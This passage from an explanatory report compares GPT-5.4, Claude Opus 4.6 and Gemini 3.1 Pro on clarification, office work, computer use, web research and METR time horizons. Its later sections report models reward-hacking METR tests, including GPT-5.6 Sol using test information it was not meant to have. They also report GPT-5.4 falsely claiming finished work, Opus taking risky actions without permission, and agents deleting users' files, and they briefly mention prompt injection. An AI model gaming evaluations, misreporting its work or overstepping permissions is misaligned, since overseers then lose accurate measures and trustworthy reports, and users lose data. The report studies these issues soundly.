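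GPT-5.4's failures did not all come from reading requests too literally. In one task that called for finding mentorship badges, it ignored the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. Opus, by contrast, sometimes submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong. It did so in eight of 20 database failures where it pursued the wrong goal or ignored a known problem.

HiL-Bench can't settle the argument between Baudis and Barski, because it excludes tasks that models could solve more than 5% of the time without asking questions. Claude's admirers praised it for getting things right when they had said too little, and the benchmark doesn't measure that ability.

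### Tests of inference

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter came closer to testing whether models could work out what users meant, but they tested the previous generation of models. In their 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone, the agent can't ask questions and has to infer what the user left out from clues. One user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can wear one and listen to a podcast. The agent should notice that the sound is in stereo and skewed to one side, and correct both settings.

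GPT-5.2 Pro met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios, Opus 4.5 in 39.5%, Gemini 3 Pro in 38.5% and the standard GPT-5.2 in 33.7%. Each figure has a margin of error of six or seven points, so the test can't reliably rank the last three. It also doesn't show the clear lead for Claude that users described a few weeks later among the newer models.

*JARVIS-Bench* (2026) includes GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in a test of reasoning about people's implicit preferences, but leaves out Gemini 3.1 Pro. There is no test in which all three models get the same short work requests, the files contain clues to the unstated parts, and the people who wrote the requests judge the results.

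### Evidence on Gemini 3.1 Pro

Nobody in Mowshowitz's collection commented on how well Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out what users meant, so the evidence comes almost entirely from benchmarks. In HiL-Bench's database tasks, Gemini found nearly as many gaps as Opus, but it asked 6.6 questions per task, compared with 4.5 for Opus. A user would have found about two-thirds of Gemini's questions irrelevant.

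*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents on 263 pairs of tasks. One version of each task was sound, and the other had a flaw that should have made the agent stop or ask. An agent got credit only if it handled both versions correctly, so it could not score well by always stopping or always going ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 59.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 48.7%. Opus 4.6 was not tested, but its successor, Opus 4.7, scored almost the same as Gemini.

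| Type of flaw | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | 69.4% | 51.4% |
| Conflicting instructions | 63.5% | 18.8% |
| Ambiguous action | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Gemini's lead on conflicting instructions is the clearest result. GPT-5.4's lead on ambiguous actions is only about five pairs. Each model ran in its own maker's harness, which may account for some of the difference. Still, the results suggest that Gemini was better than GPT-5.4 at noticing when instructions conflicted. Nothing in the early reviews suggested this.

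### Why did users disagree?

Claude's advantage may partly reflect habit, since people who had used it for months had learned to write prompts for it. Lambert said he needed to learn to interact with GPT-5.4 differently, and Daniel Losey partly blamed himself for communicating worse with it than with Opus. Anthropic soon warned its own users of a similar problem with Opus 4.7, which took instructions literally, so prompts written for earlier Claude models could produce unexpected results. But habit can't be the whole explanation, because lennx already used Codex for code reviews and still found GPT-5.4 much worse than Claude at working out intent.

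Users who spell out everything they want in their prompts may never notice a difference between the models, because they leave little to infer. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tested the effect of explicit instructions on later models. When the instructions stated what a response had to contain, the share of GPT-6 Astra's responses that passed the checks rose from 51% to 94%. Claude and Gemini models also improved. Joe Devon chose this approach in March, planning to get better at prompting GPT-5.4.

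Reasoning effort is a weak explanation for Baudis's results, since he ran GPT-5.4 at xhigh and Opus only at medium. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found that extended thinking added only about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5.

Ji and colleagues ran the same small OpenAI coding model in two harnesses. It asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode. They suspect that asking is easier in Codex because it provides a ready-made tool for asking questions. GPT-5.4 might therefore have asked more questions in Codex than it did on HiL-Bench, which used a different harness. The three models still behaved very differently on HiL-Bench with identical tools, so the harness explains only part of the gap.

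Training probably explains most of the remaining difference. Trinh and colleagues trained a small open model by rewarding it for relevant questions. The model became better at asking questions and solved more tasks, and training on database work also helped with programming.

OpenAI's models also changed considerably from one version to the next. In *LHAW* (2026), which removed details from long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions more often than any other model and scored 22 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro when it could ask. GPT-5.4 rarely asked on HiL-Bench, although differences between the tests may explain some of that. GPT-5.5 solved 29% of the HiL-Bench tasks when it had to ask, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 24% for Opus 4.6.

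In March, some users dealt with the difference by dividing the work between the models. One reader of Lambert's review used Opus 4.6 to work out what a task was about, then had GPT-5.4 explore the relevant code. Opus then checked the direction and rewrote the instructions, and GPT-5.4 carried them out.

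## Which was best at office work and at operating a computer?

GPT-5.4 did best of the three on most tests of office work and was particularly good with spreadsheets. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 was sometimes tiny, and Opus produced more polished documents. The two scored almost the same at operating a computer through the screen. Gemini 3.1 Pro was weaker at producing office documents but had the highest score for web research. None of the three could reliably produce work that was ready to send to a client.

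### GDPval

The most prominent number in OpenAI's launch came from GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built the benchmark. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own jobs. The tasks ask for finished products such as a sales presentation, an accounting spreadsheet or a schedule for an urgent care clinic.

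The average task takes an expert seven hours. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for the 220 public tasks, so a few very long ones probably raise the average.

To grade a task, another expert in the same occupation compares the model's work with a human professional's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rates the model's work as good as the human's or better.

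GPT-5.4 scored 83.0%, up from 70.9% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at a slightly lower reasoning effort, which may explain a little of the gain.

Ties count in the model's favour, so the score can look more impressive than it is. If experts preferred the model's work in 40% of comparisons, called 40% a tie and preferred the human's work in 20%, the model would score 80%. The score also doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 could do 83% of anyone's job.

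OpenAI's launch table compared GPT-5.4 only with the company's own models. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported scores of 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6. Gemini was clearly behind. GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.7 by 2.7 points, a small margin for a test in which two human experts agree on the better product only 71% of the time.

GDPval also leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. Each request contains all the context the model needs, and the model gets one attempt and can't ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that required proprietary software or communication with other people, and they found that models did worse when given less context. On HiL-Bench, GPT-5.4 rarely asked about missing information, so a test with complete instructions suited it.

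### Artificial Analysis's version

Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, and reports the results as Elo ratings. Elo is a system from chess that turns the results of head-to-head comparisons into a single number. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Anthropic reported at launch that Opus 4.6 was about 144 points ahead of GPT-5.2, which corresponds to winning 70% of comparisons. Google's own table gave Opus 1606 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1317, a lead that corresponds to Opus winning 84%.

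GPT-5.4 closed the gap, and Mowshowitz reported that it was about 1% ahead of Opus 4.6. If that means 1% of the rating, or about 16 points, GPT-5.4 would win about 52 of every 100 comparisons with Opus 4.6. An office choosing between the two could ignore that difference.

Gemini did much better on APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work. Google reported 33.5% for Gemini and 29.8% for Opus 4.6. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Gemini topped Mercor's banking and consulting rankings before GPT-5.4 came out and took first place overall.

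Gemini did well on APEX-Agents and badly on GDPval-AA, perhaps because it was good at working out an answer but poor at turning it into a finished spreadsheet or presentation. Only 17% of the investment-banking tasks in APEX-Agents require the agent to produce a file.

### Investment banking

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do. A team at Handshake AI developed the tasks with 502 current and former bankers. A typical task is to build a spreadsheet that values a company or a slide deck for a client meeting. The model has to find the relevant figures in a folder of documents, a market data service and company filings, and often produce several files that agree with each other. Each task took human bankers five hours on average and up to 21 hours.

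Each task has a checklist written by bankers, with 150 pass-or-fail criteria on average. The criteria carry weights from 1 for "nice to have" to 10 for "critical", and the score is

100 × (weight of the criteria passed) / (weight of all criteria)

An AI grader applied the checklist. It agreed with human bankers on 88.2% of criteria, slightly more often than the bankers agreed with each other.

Every model attempted every task three times in the same harness. GPT-5.4 came first, but it failed nearly half of the criteria and met all the critical ones on only 2% of tasks. Bankers reviewed a selection of the models' work and judged none of it ready to send as it was. By a looser standard, meant to identify work needing at most light edits, GPT-5.4 passed 16% of tasks on a single attempt and 13% on all three.

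GPT-5.4 made some basic finance mistakes. In one merger model, it added $75 million of cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting them from expenses. This might not change the profit, but it would overstate the combined company's revenue by $75 million.

Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on 54% of the 100 tasks, which is effectively a draw because the standard error is about five points. Opus also scored slightly lower than the older GPT-5.2 (53.2 against 56.1), although it was far ahead of both GPT-5.2 and Gemini on GDPval-AA.

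Opus was held back because it systematically typed most of the key values into its spreadsheets as fixed numbers instead of writing formulas to calculate them. If a banker changes the assumed growth rate in such a spreadsheet, the valuation stays the same. Lau and colleagues note that the files looked promising until someone inspected them closely, so a less thorough grader could easily have missed the problem.

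Opus led on whether work was presentable to a client and on risk and compliance. GPT-5.4 led on following instructions, keeping figures consistent and making calculations easy to check. In OpenAI's original GDPval study in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 similarly did best on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy.

GPT-5.4 matched professionals in 83% of comparisons on GDPval but produced nothing a bank would send out on BankerToolBench, because the two tests measure different things. In GDPval, an expert judges whether the model's product is better than one particular human's. Work on BankerToolBench is graded against a long list of requirements, some of which human work might fail too. The banking tasks also require the agent to find its own data and keep several files consistent, which GDPval mostly does not.

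OpenAI's own finance tests gave mixed results as well. On an internal test of spreadsheet models a junior banker might build, GPT-5.4 scored 87.3%, up from 68.4% for GPT-5.2. On FinanceAgent, a test of financial research, it scored 56.0%, down from 59.5% for GPT-5.2.

### How a model operates a desktop

Much office work takes place in programs that have no API, such as an old booking system or an insurer's website. A model can still use them through the screen, in a loop:

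1. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model along with the user's request.
2. The model works out what is on the screen and what to do next. To send an email, for example, it first has to find the button that opens a new message.
3. It replies with an action, such as "click at 640, 212", where the numbers give the distance in pixels from the left and top edges of the screen.
4. The harness carries out the click and takes another screenshot.
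5. The model checks whether the click worked and chooses the next action, until it finishes or gives up.

Small errors add up over a long task. If a job takes 50 actions and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes all 50 without a mistake only about 60% of the time. A good agent therefore has to notice and correct its mistakes, such as a click that opens the wrong menu.

Agents can also make errors of judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 says the model sometimes took risky actions in coding and computer use without asking permission. On a desktop, this could mean sending a message or changing a record that the user only wanted to look at.

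### OSWorld-Verified

OSWorld-Verified tests whether a model can complete tasks on a real desktop using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%. Anthropic had reported 72.7% for Opus 4.6, and humans scored 72.4%. Neither Google's launch table nor OpenAI's comparison in April included a score for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

OpenAI advertised the result as better than human performance, but the human figure comes from the original OSWorld. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* explains that OSWorld-Verified, released in July 2025, changed the tasks, the grading and the technical set-up. People might score higher or lower on the new version. A 2.6-point lead over the old human score is also weak evidence that GPT-5.4 could replace someone who has used the same software for years.

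The 2.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus means little, because each company ran the test itself and image settings alone can change a score by more than that. For example, full-resolution screenshots raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score by more than nine points, to 74.0%.

Resolution matters because shrinking a screenshot can make button labels unreadable to the model. Reducing a screenshot from 3,840 to 2,048 pixels wide, for example, shrinks a 20-pixel-wide button to about 11 pixels.

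With the better setting, GPT-5.3-Codex scored only one point below GPT-5.4. OpenAI emphasised the improvement over GPT-5.2, which scored 47.3%. People who used OpenAI's general models did get that improvement, but Codex users already had most of it.

GPT-5.4's improvement on browser-only tests varied widely. It scored 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, barely above GPT-5.2's 65.4%. On Online-Mind2Web, it scored 92.8% using screenshots alone, compared with 70.9% for the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser.

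Agents can also do office work by calling other programs directly, without looking at a screen, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was competitive with GPT-5.4 at this. One task in the Toolathlon benchmark is to save students' assignments from emails, grade them and enter the marks in a spreadsheet. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 scored 54.6% on Toolathlon and Gemini 48.8%. On MCP Atlas, another benchmark of this kind, Gemini scored 69.2%, GPT-5.4 67.2% and Opus 4.6 59.5%.

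### A near-zero score for Gemini

*PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested only pointing. Each of its 1,500 questions gives the model a screenshot and an instruction, such as to select a spreadsheet cell or place the cursor between two letters, and the model has to give the right position on the screen. The paper tested Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Claude model, but not Opus 4.6.

| Correct positions | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
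|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 88.8% | 63.2% | 0.0% |
| Text documents | 49.0% | 25.0% | 0.2% |
| Professional software | 78.8% | 50.4% | 0.4% |
| Average | 72.2% | 46.2% | 0.2% |

Gemini's average is lower than the 0.3% a program would get by always clicking the centre of the screen. The most likely reason is a mismatch of units. Sacco and colleagues found that a later Google model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, usually gave positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000, although the instructions asked for pixels.

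The centre of the 1,024 by 768 pixel screen is at (512, 384) in pixels, but at (500, 500) on a scale from 0 to 1,000. If the harness reads (500, 500) as pixels, a click meant for the centre lands 12 pixels too far left and 116 pixels too low, which is enough to miss almost any button.

When the team converted Gemini 3.7 Flash's answers to pixels, its score rose from 3.1% to 78.1%. They did not publish a converted score for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the test doesn't show how well that model could point. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw score shows that a developer who ran it in a harness built for another company's model could wrongly conclude that it couldn't use a computer.

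On PointerBench, GPT-5.4 scored 26 points lower than Sonnet 4.6 and did worst in text documents, where the targets are smallest. The benchmark uses small screenshots, so GPT-5.4's ability to read very large images didn't help. It also doesn't test planning, and an agent that points less accurately can still complete a task by noticing its mistakes or using keyboard shortcuts.

Reports from real use were few but positive. Jamie Cuffe tried GPT-5.4 on insurance companies' websites that had not changed in 20 years and required hundreds of correct entries, and said it was the first model to pass. An OpenAI customer tested it on about 30,000 websites for property taxes and homeowners' associations. GPT-5.4 succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time, compared with 73% to 79% for earlier models built for computer use.

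Both reports are about filling in long, repetitive forms, which suits such an agent because the work is dull and the steps are predictable. Neither compared GPT-5.4 with Opus 4.6 in detail. Mowshowitz said that hardly anyone seemed to be testing OpenAI's claims about computer use.

### Web research

BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure facts online. It has 1,266 questions, each with a short answer that takes persistence to track down. All three models did well on it:

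| | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% |
| Opus 4.6 | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7% |

The standard GPT-5.4 scored 17 points higher than GPT-5.2 but still came last of the three main models. With this many questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus is negligible, and Gemini's three-point lead over GPT-5.4 is just large enough to take seriously. But as on Humanity's Last Exam, the companies' different search tools and blocklists could explain a difference that size.

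On 6 March, the day after GPT-5.4 came out, Anthropic reported that it had used a better method of detecting cheating and found three more questions that Opus 4.6 had answered in an unintended way. Marking them wrong lowered the model's published score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

Users preferred GPT-5.4's search to Claude's, including some who otherwise disliked GPT-5.4. Nabeel Qureshi called its search thorough, precise and "not prone to errors".

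The users and the benchmark may both be right. A model gets credit on a BrowseComp question only for finding the one correct answer, but someone who asks about a medical treatment or a supplier usually wants a complete and well-checked account. Users were also judging the search built into ChatGPT and the Claude app, whereas the companies used special set-ups for the benchmark. Hardly any users compared GPT-5.4 with Gemini, so their preference is not evidence against Gemini's higher score.

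### Spreadsheets, slides and legal work

The tests help to weigh Qureshi's praise for GPT-5.4's spreadsheet analysis against Rasmus Fonnesbæk's complaints about crashes and poor spreadsheets and slides.

BankerToolBench partly contradicts Fonnesbæk, since GPT-5.4 was unusually good at producing Excel files in that test. His complaint about slides conflicts less with the tests. In OpenAI's comparison, people preferred GPT-5.4's presentations to GPT-5.2's 68% of the time, but that doesn't show they were better than Claude's. The crashes may have come from the app he used, and a benchmark that scores only the finished files would not detect them.

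Tim Schnabel thought GPT-5.4 Pro was the best model so far for legal analysis, although its replies were shorter than those of GPT-5.2 Pro. A legal customer quoted by OpenAI said GPT-5.4 scored 91% on the customer's own BigLaw Bench and praised its accuracy on long contracts, but gave no scores for Opus or Gemini.

### Jones's blind comparison

In *GPT-5.4 beat human performance on desktop tasks*, Nate B. Jones, who writes and makes videos about AI, compared all three models on everyday work that people might give an assistant. He ran six evaluations, labelling the outputs by number so that the judge did not know which model had produced them, and a second person checked the results. His method was fairer than most reviewers', but six evaluations are too few for an overall ranking.

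The hardest evaluation imitated a small business with chaotic records. The models had to turn 465 files into one clean database. The files included spreadsheets, contact cards, damaged data files and photographs of handwritten receipts. Two summaries of Jones's video *GPT-5.4 Let Mickey Mouse Into a Production Database. Nobody Noticed* (2026) give the results:

| | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
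| Share of files covered | 99% | 75% |
| Problems flagged for a person to check | 394 | 19 |
| Tables in the database | 30 | 13 |
| Time taken | 56 minutes | 15 minutes |

Gemini took 21 minutes. GPT-5.4 handled every type of file, including the receipts, but it accepted "Mickey Mouse" as a real customer and a $25,000 car wash as a real sale. It also listed 278 customers instead of 176 because it didn't merge duplicates. Its 394 warnings weren't sorted by importance, so the business owner would have had to read them all to find the ones that mattered.

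Claude's result was tidier and easier to use, but Claude had skipped the Excel files. According to the video's study guide, it found the files but didn't install the free software library it needed to open them, even though that would have taken seconds.

Jones considered GPT-5.4's lack of judgement its defining weakness. For this job, though, Claude's omission could have been the worse mistake, because a missing customer is harder to spot in a list than one named Mickey Mouse. GPT-5.4's database needed a long clean-up, while somebody had to check that Claude's included all the files.

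GPT-5.4 clearly won on a numerical task, forecasting how many games the Seattle Seahawks would win in the 2026 season. It built a six-tab workbook that estimated the team's chance of winning each game and combined those chances into a probability for every possible number of wins. It also listed the weaknesses of its method. Opus produced a neater three-tab workbook with a simpler analysis. But on a difficult product-management decision, Opus gave the right answer, while GPT-5.4 gave a logical but wrong one.

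The largest difference Jones found was between two settings of GPT-5.4. The model tied for first place on factual accuracy with thinking switched on, but came last in ChatGPT's auto mode, which automatically selects whether the model thinks before answering. Jones expected almost everyone to use auto mode because it was the default, and advised people to switch to thinking whenever they used GPT-5.4 for work.

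## Which could be relied on for long tasks without supervision?

None of the three models was reliable enough to leave alone with a long task. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks by itself that take a human about 12 hours, compared with about six hours for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, these estimates are for tasks that a model completes only half the time, and they are very uncertain. GPT-5.4's estimate also depends on whether cheating counts as success.

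### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time a model can work alone. A model with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a human expert 12 hours. The model may need far less time, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

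METR calculates the horizon in four steps:

1. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average. Times of two and eight hours, for example, give a length of four hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates.
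2. The AI agent attempts each task six times, up to a limit on time and tokens. Each attempt either passes or fails.
3. METR looks for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Software and staff flag suspicious attempts, and several human reviewers decide how to score them.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

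The curve is a logistic function. If a task takes a human *t* hours, the model's predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the chance is one half when *t* equals *h*. The other number, *β*, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the model's results.

A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. METR reports that GPT-5, for example, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

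The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The human completion times come from people new to the project, so somebody who knows the code well might do a "12-hour" task much faster.

### The results for the three models

METR published its result for Opus 4.6 in February and its results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. Mowshowitz's *AI #164* puts Gemini's 50% horizon at 6.4 hours, but another listing of METR's results puts it at 5 hours 50 minutes. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published horizons using METR's formula.

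| | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 12 hours | 5.8–6.4 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 1 hour 10 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Predicted success on a one-hour task | 81% | about 86% | 79% |
| Predicted success on a 12-hour task | 50% | 32–35% | 36% |

Opus had twice the horizon of the other two models, but its lead in the chance of success was much smaller. It was about 15 percentage points ahead on a 12-hour task. On a one-hour task the three were close, with Gemini slightly ahead.

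Most people who want to leave an agent alone need it to succeed much more than half the time, so the 80% horizon is more relevant to them. Mowshowitz noted that Gemini's was a record when METR published it. But gentic.news gives it a 95% confidence interval of 52 minutes to 2 hours 39 minutes, which includes the estimates for both other models. A careful user could have trusted any of the three with tasks that take a person about an hour, but would still have had to expect about one in five to fail.

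METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would be closer to what "reliable" usually means. Measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

### Why Opus's estimate fell from 14.5 hours

METR first estimated 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, and some early comparisons with GPT-5.4 used that number. METR lowered the estimate to 12 hours when it corrected a mistake in its statistics on 3 March, two days before GPT-5.4 came out.

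METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the old method penalized steep curves. This made every model's curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve drops to 50% success at a longer task length, so the 50% horizon came out too long. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and Opus's fell by 17%. Opus's 80% horizon rose from 63 to 70 minutes, because the flatter curves had made 80% horizons too short.

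### How certain was Opus's lead?

The 12-hour figure remains uncertain even after the correction. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 31 of its 228 test tasks would take a human eight hours or more. A model as strong as Opus passes most of the short tasks, so the estimate depends heavily on the few long ones. METR later warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

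METR tried several other reasonable ways to calculate the horizon, and most of them shortened it:

- **Private tasks only.** About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Without them, Opus's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning problems that involve optimisation, which Opus is generally good at.
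- **No failures on easy tasks.** METR replaced Opus's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and pushed its 50% point out to 12 hours.
- **Errors in the human times.** A single person's time can easily be two or three times too long or too short. The longest tasks are the most likely to be overestimates, and correcting for this might shorten the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR considered that figure very uncertain.

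The choice of tasks matters more than any of these. METR's confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to double it, which would put GPT-5.4 between about 3 and 11 hours and Opus between 6 and 24. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argued that intervals this wide make the test useless for comparing models released close together. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable.

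That criticism goes a little too far for Opus and GPT-5.4. Both models did the same tasks, so comparing their separate intervals overstates the uncertainty in the gap, as it did with the scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Opus was probably better at the longest tasks, but its lead may have been much smaller than a factor of two, since its 7.2 hours on private tasks is not far above GPT-5.4's 5.7 hours on all tasks. METR calculated the private-task figure before it had measured GPT-5.4, so there is no matching figure for that model.

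### When cheating counts as success

GPT-5.4's time horizon is 5.7 hours under METR's standard method, which counts reward hacking as failure. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that the horizon rises to about 13 hours if attempts that used reward hacking count as successes. The article is labelled as AI-generated and wrongly describes the horizon as the time a model can operate alone, but its lower figure agrees with METR's.

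GPT-5.4's 13 hours can't be compared directly with Opus 4.6's 12 hours, because the Opus figure counts any hacking as failure and Smith gives no Opus figure under the looser rule used for GPT-5.4. Even if both had been scored under the same rule, a one-hour difference would be far too small to show that either model was ahead.

A change in scoring can more than double the result because there are so few long tasks. If a model cheats on several of them, counting those attempts as successes instead of failures raises the long-task end of the curve and moves the 50% point a long way.

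Neither rule for scoring cheating clearly gives the better estimate of GPT-5.4's ability. Counting a cheated task as a failure can underestimate the model, which might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. The lower figure, which counts cheating as failure, is the better guide for someone planning to run the model unsupervised. That person needs the work done, and a hacked result can be worse than an obvious failure because it looks finished.

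One user in Mowshowitz's collection, papaya, had been looking forward to METR's time-horizon result and felt that GPT-5.4 "doubles it again". METR had put GPT-5.3-Codex at 6.5 hours. GPT-5.4 doubled that only if cheating counted as success, and did no better under the standard rule.

The problem got worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June. METR caught it exploiting the tests more often than any public model it had run in the same harness, according to eWeek's July 2026 report on the evaluation. The model sometimes got hold of information about the tests that it was not supposed to have. Its horizon was

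- 11.3 hours with those attempts counted as failures, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours
- 71 hours with them left out
- more than 270 hours with them counted as successes.

METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It added that the prompt, the wording of the task and the harness can affect how often a model cheats. The same caution applies to GPT-5.4's two figures, which come from one set-up.

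### Work that was not finished

Early testers of GPT-5.4 had a similar problem in ordinary use. Dan Shipper of Every described several cases in which the model "did a task incorrectly and lied about it", in addition to the premature claims of completion and the unrequested login redesign that he and Parrott reported.

Shipper used the word "lied", but an observer usually can't tell whether a model recorded the failure in its reasoning or missed it. Either way, if the final report is unreliable, the user has to inspect the work, which can take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

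False reports of this kind may come from training. *My picture of the present in AI* describes agents that give up on a task and invent a reason it can't be done, and attributes this, like reward hacking, to bad incentives in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. If the scoring can't distinguish good work from work that only looks good, training rewards both equally. The essay is about AI agents in general, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 was worse than Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

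The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI checked for deceptive behaviour before the release. The company took anonymised conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each and labelled the replies automatically. It saw no sign of a very large increase in misbehaviour. But because GPT-5.4 wrote only the last reply in each conversation, this is a poor test of how honestly it reports on hours of its own work.

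Shipper still kept GPT-5.4 as the main model for his own agent in OpenClaw, and after a few tweaks it became Every's preferred model there, partly because it cost half as much as Opus 4.6. Such a model may be good enough for someone who reads the agent's messages every day and can correct it, but an agent that changes a company's files overnight needs a more reliable one.

### Did it keep going?

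Reports on GPT-5.4's persistence were mixed, but more were positive than negative. The automation company Zapier tested it on hundreds of workflows and, in a testimonial that OpenAI published, called it "the most persistent model to date". Zapier said the model finished jobs that previous models had given up on.

Some users, including Eleanor Berger, also preferred GPT-5.4 to Claude in this respect. Dhavan, another user in Mowshowitz's collection, gave each model different tasks and sometimes found GPT-5.4 more "on task" than Opus, though he was still trying to work out why he felt that way.

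Some fans of Opus 4.6 thought it was lazy, and Mowshowitz quotes a post in which one of them affectionately calls it that. He also says that the forecaster Nate Silver had trouble keeping Claude focused on the details of a football model, and that he had noticed Claude not caring much about similar tasks in his own use.

The main evidence against relying on GPT-5.4 for long tasks is Matt Shumer's experience in OpenClaw, where the model kept stopping before it had finished. Reviewers at Every used the same harness and were satisfied after some adjustments, so Shumer's problem may have come from the settings. Neither Shumer nor Every published enough detail to check this.

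These reports seem to contradict METR's result, in which Opus had the longer horizon, but METR measures more than persistence. In its test, an attempt fails if the model works for hours but delivers something wrong. Most of the users who praised GPT-5.4 for continuing to work didn't say how often the finished result was correct.

### Deleting and undoing work

An agent with access to someone's files can also permanently delete their work when given an instruction such as "clean the folder". OpenAI had found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the run.

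OpenAI tried to train this out of GPT-5.3-Codex. During training, a simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model earned a reward for leaving them alone. OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids accidental damage. OpenAI says GPT-5.4 did about as well on it as GPT-5.3-Codex. Mowshowitz welcomed the test but said the score was still not that close to the maximum of 1.

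A second test covers a harder situation, in which an agent has been changing a project for hours and the user has meanwhile fixed a few things in the same files. The user then asks the agent to undo its work. The agent has to remember which changes were its own and remove only those, because restoring the old version of every file would also erase the user's fixes.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to preserve the user's work during long tasks, and it did this much better than earlier models. Mowshowitz summed up the improvement as "from never to sometimes". GPT-5.4 still failed about 50% of the time, and he concluded that people probably couldn't rely on it for this yet. Anyone who did would have needed a backup, or a separate copy of the project for the agent to work in.

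OpenAI ran both tests only on its own models, so they don't show whether Opus or Gemini was safer. Anthropic had admitted that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without permission. In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol came out, eWeek mentioned developers' reports that the model had deleted files and production data. Some developers had given it very broad permissions, and the reports didn't point to one common defect.

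Agents that read email or web pages also risk prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 resisted these attacks better than its predecessor when they came through email, but slightly worse when they came through the results of other tools. OpenAI took the test examples from the same data it used for training, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model would resist new kinds of attack.

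### Memory over a long session

When a long task outgrows the context window, Codex uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the session with a shorter version. Papaya wrote that OpenAI had "solved compaction" with GPT-5.4 and that the context window now felt infinite. Ninad Pathak, another user quoted by Mowshowitz, disagreed, saying that Claude kept its context across edits while Codex dropped it on every run.

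The alternative is to keep everything in a very large context window. OpenAI tested how well this works with a version of the MRCR benchmark in which the model must reproduce a particular one of eight very similar passages hidden in a long conversation.

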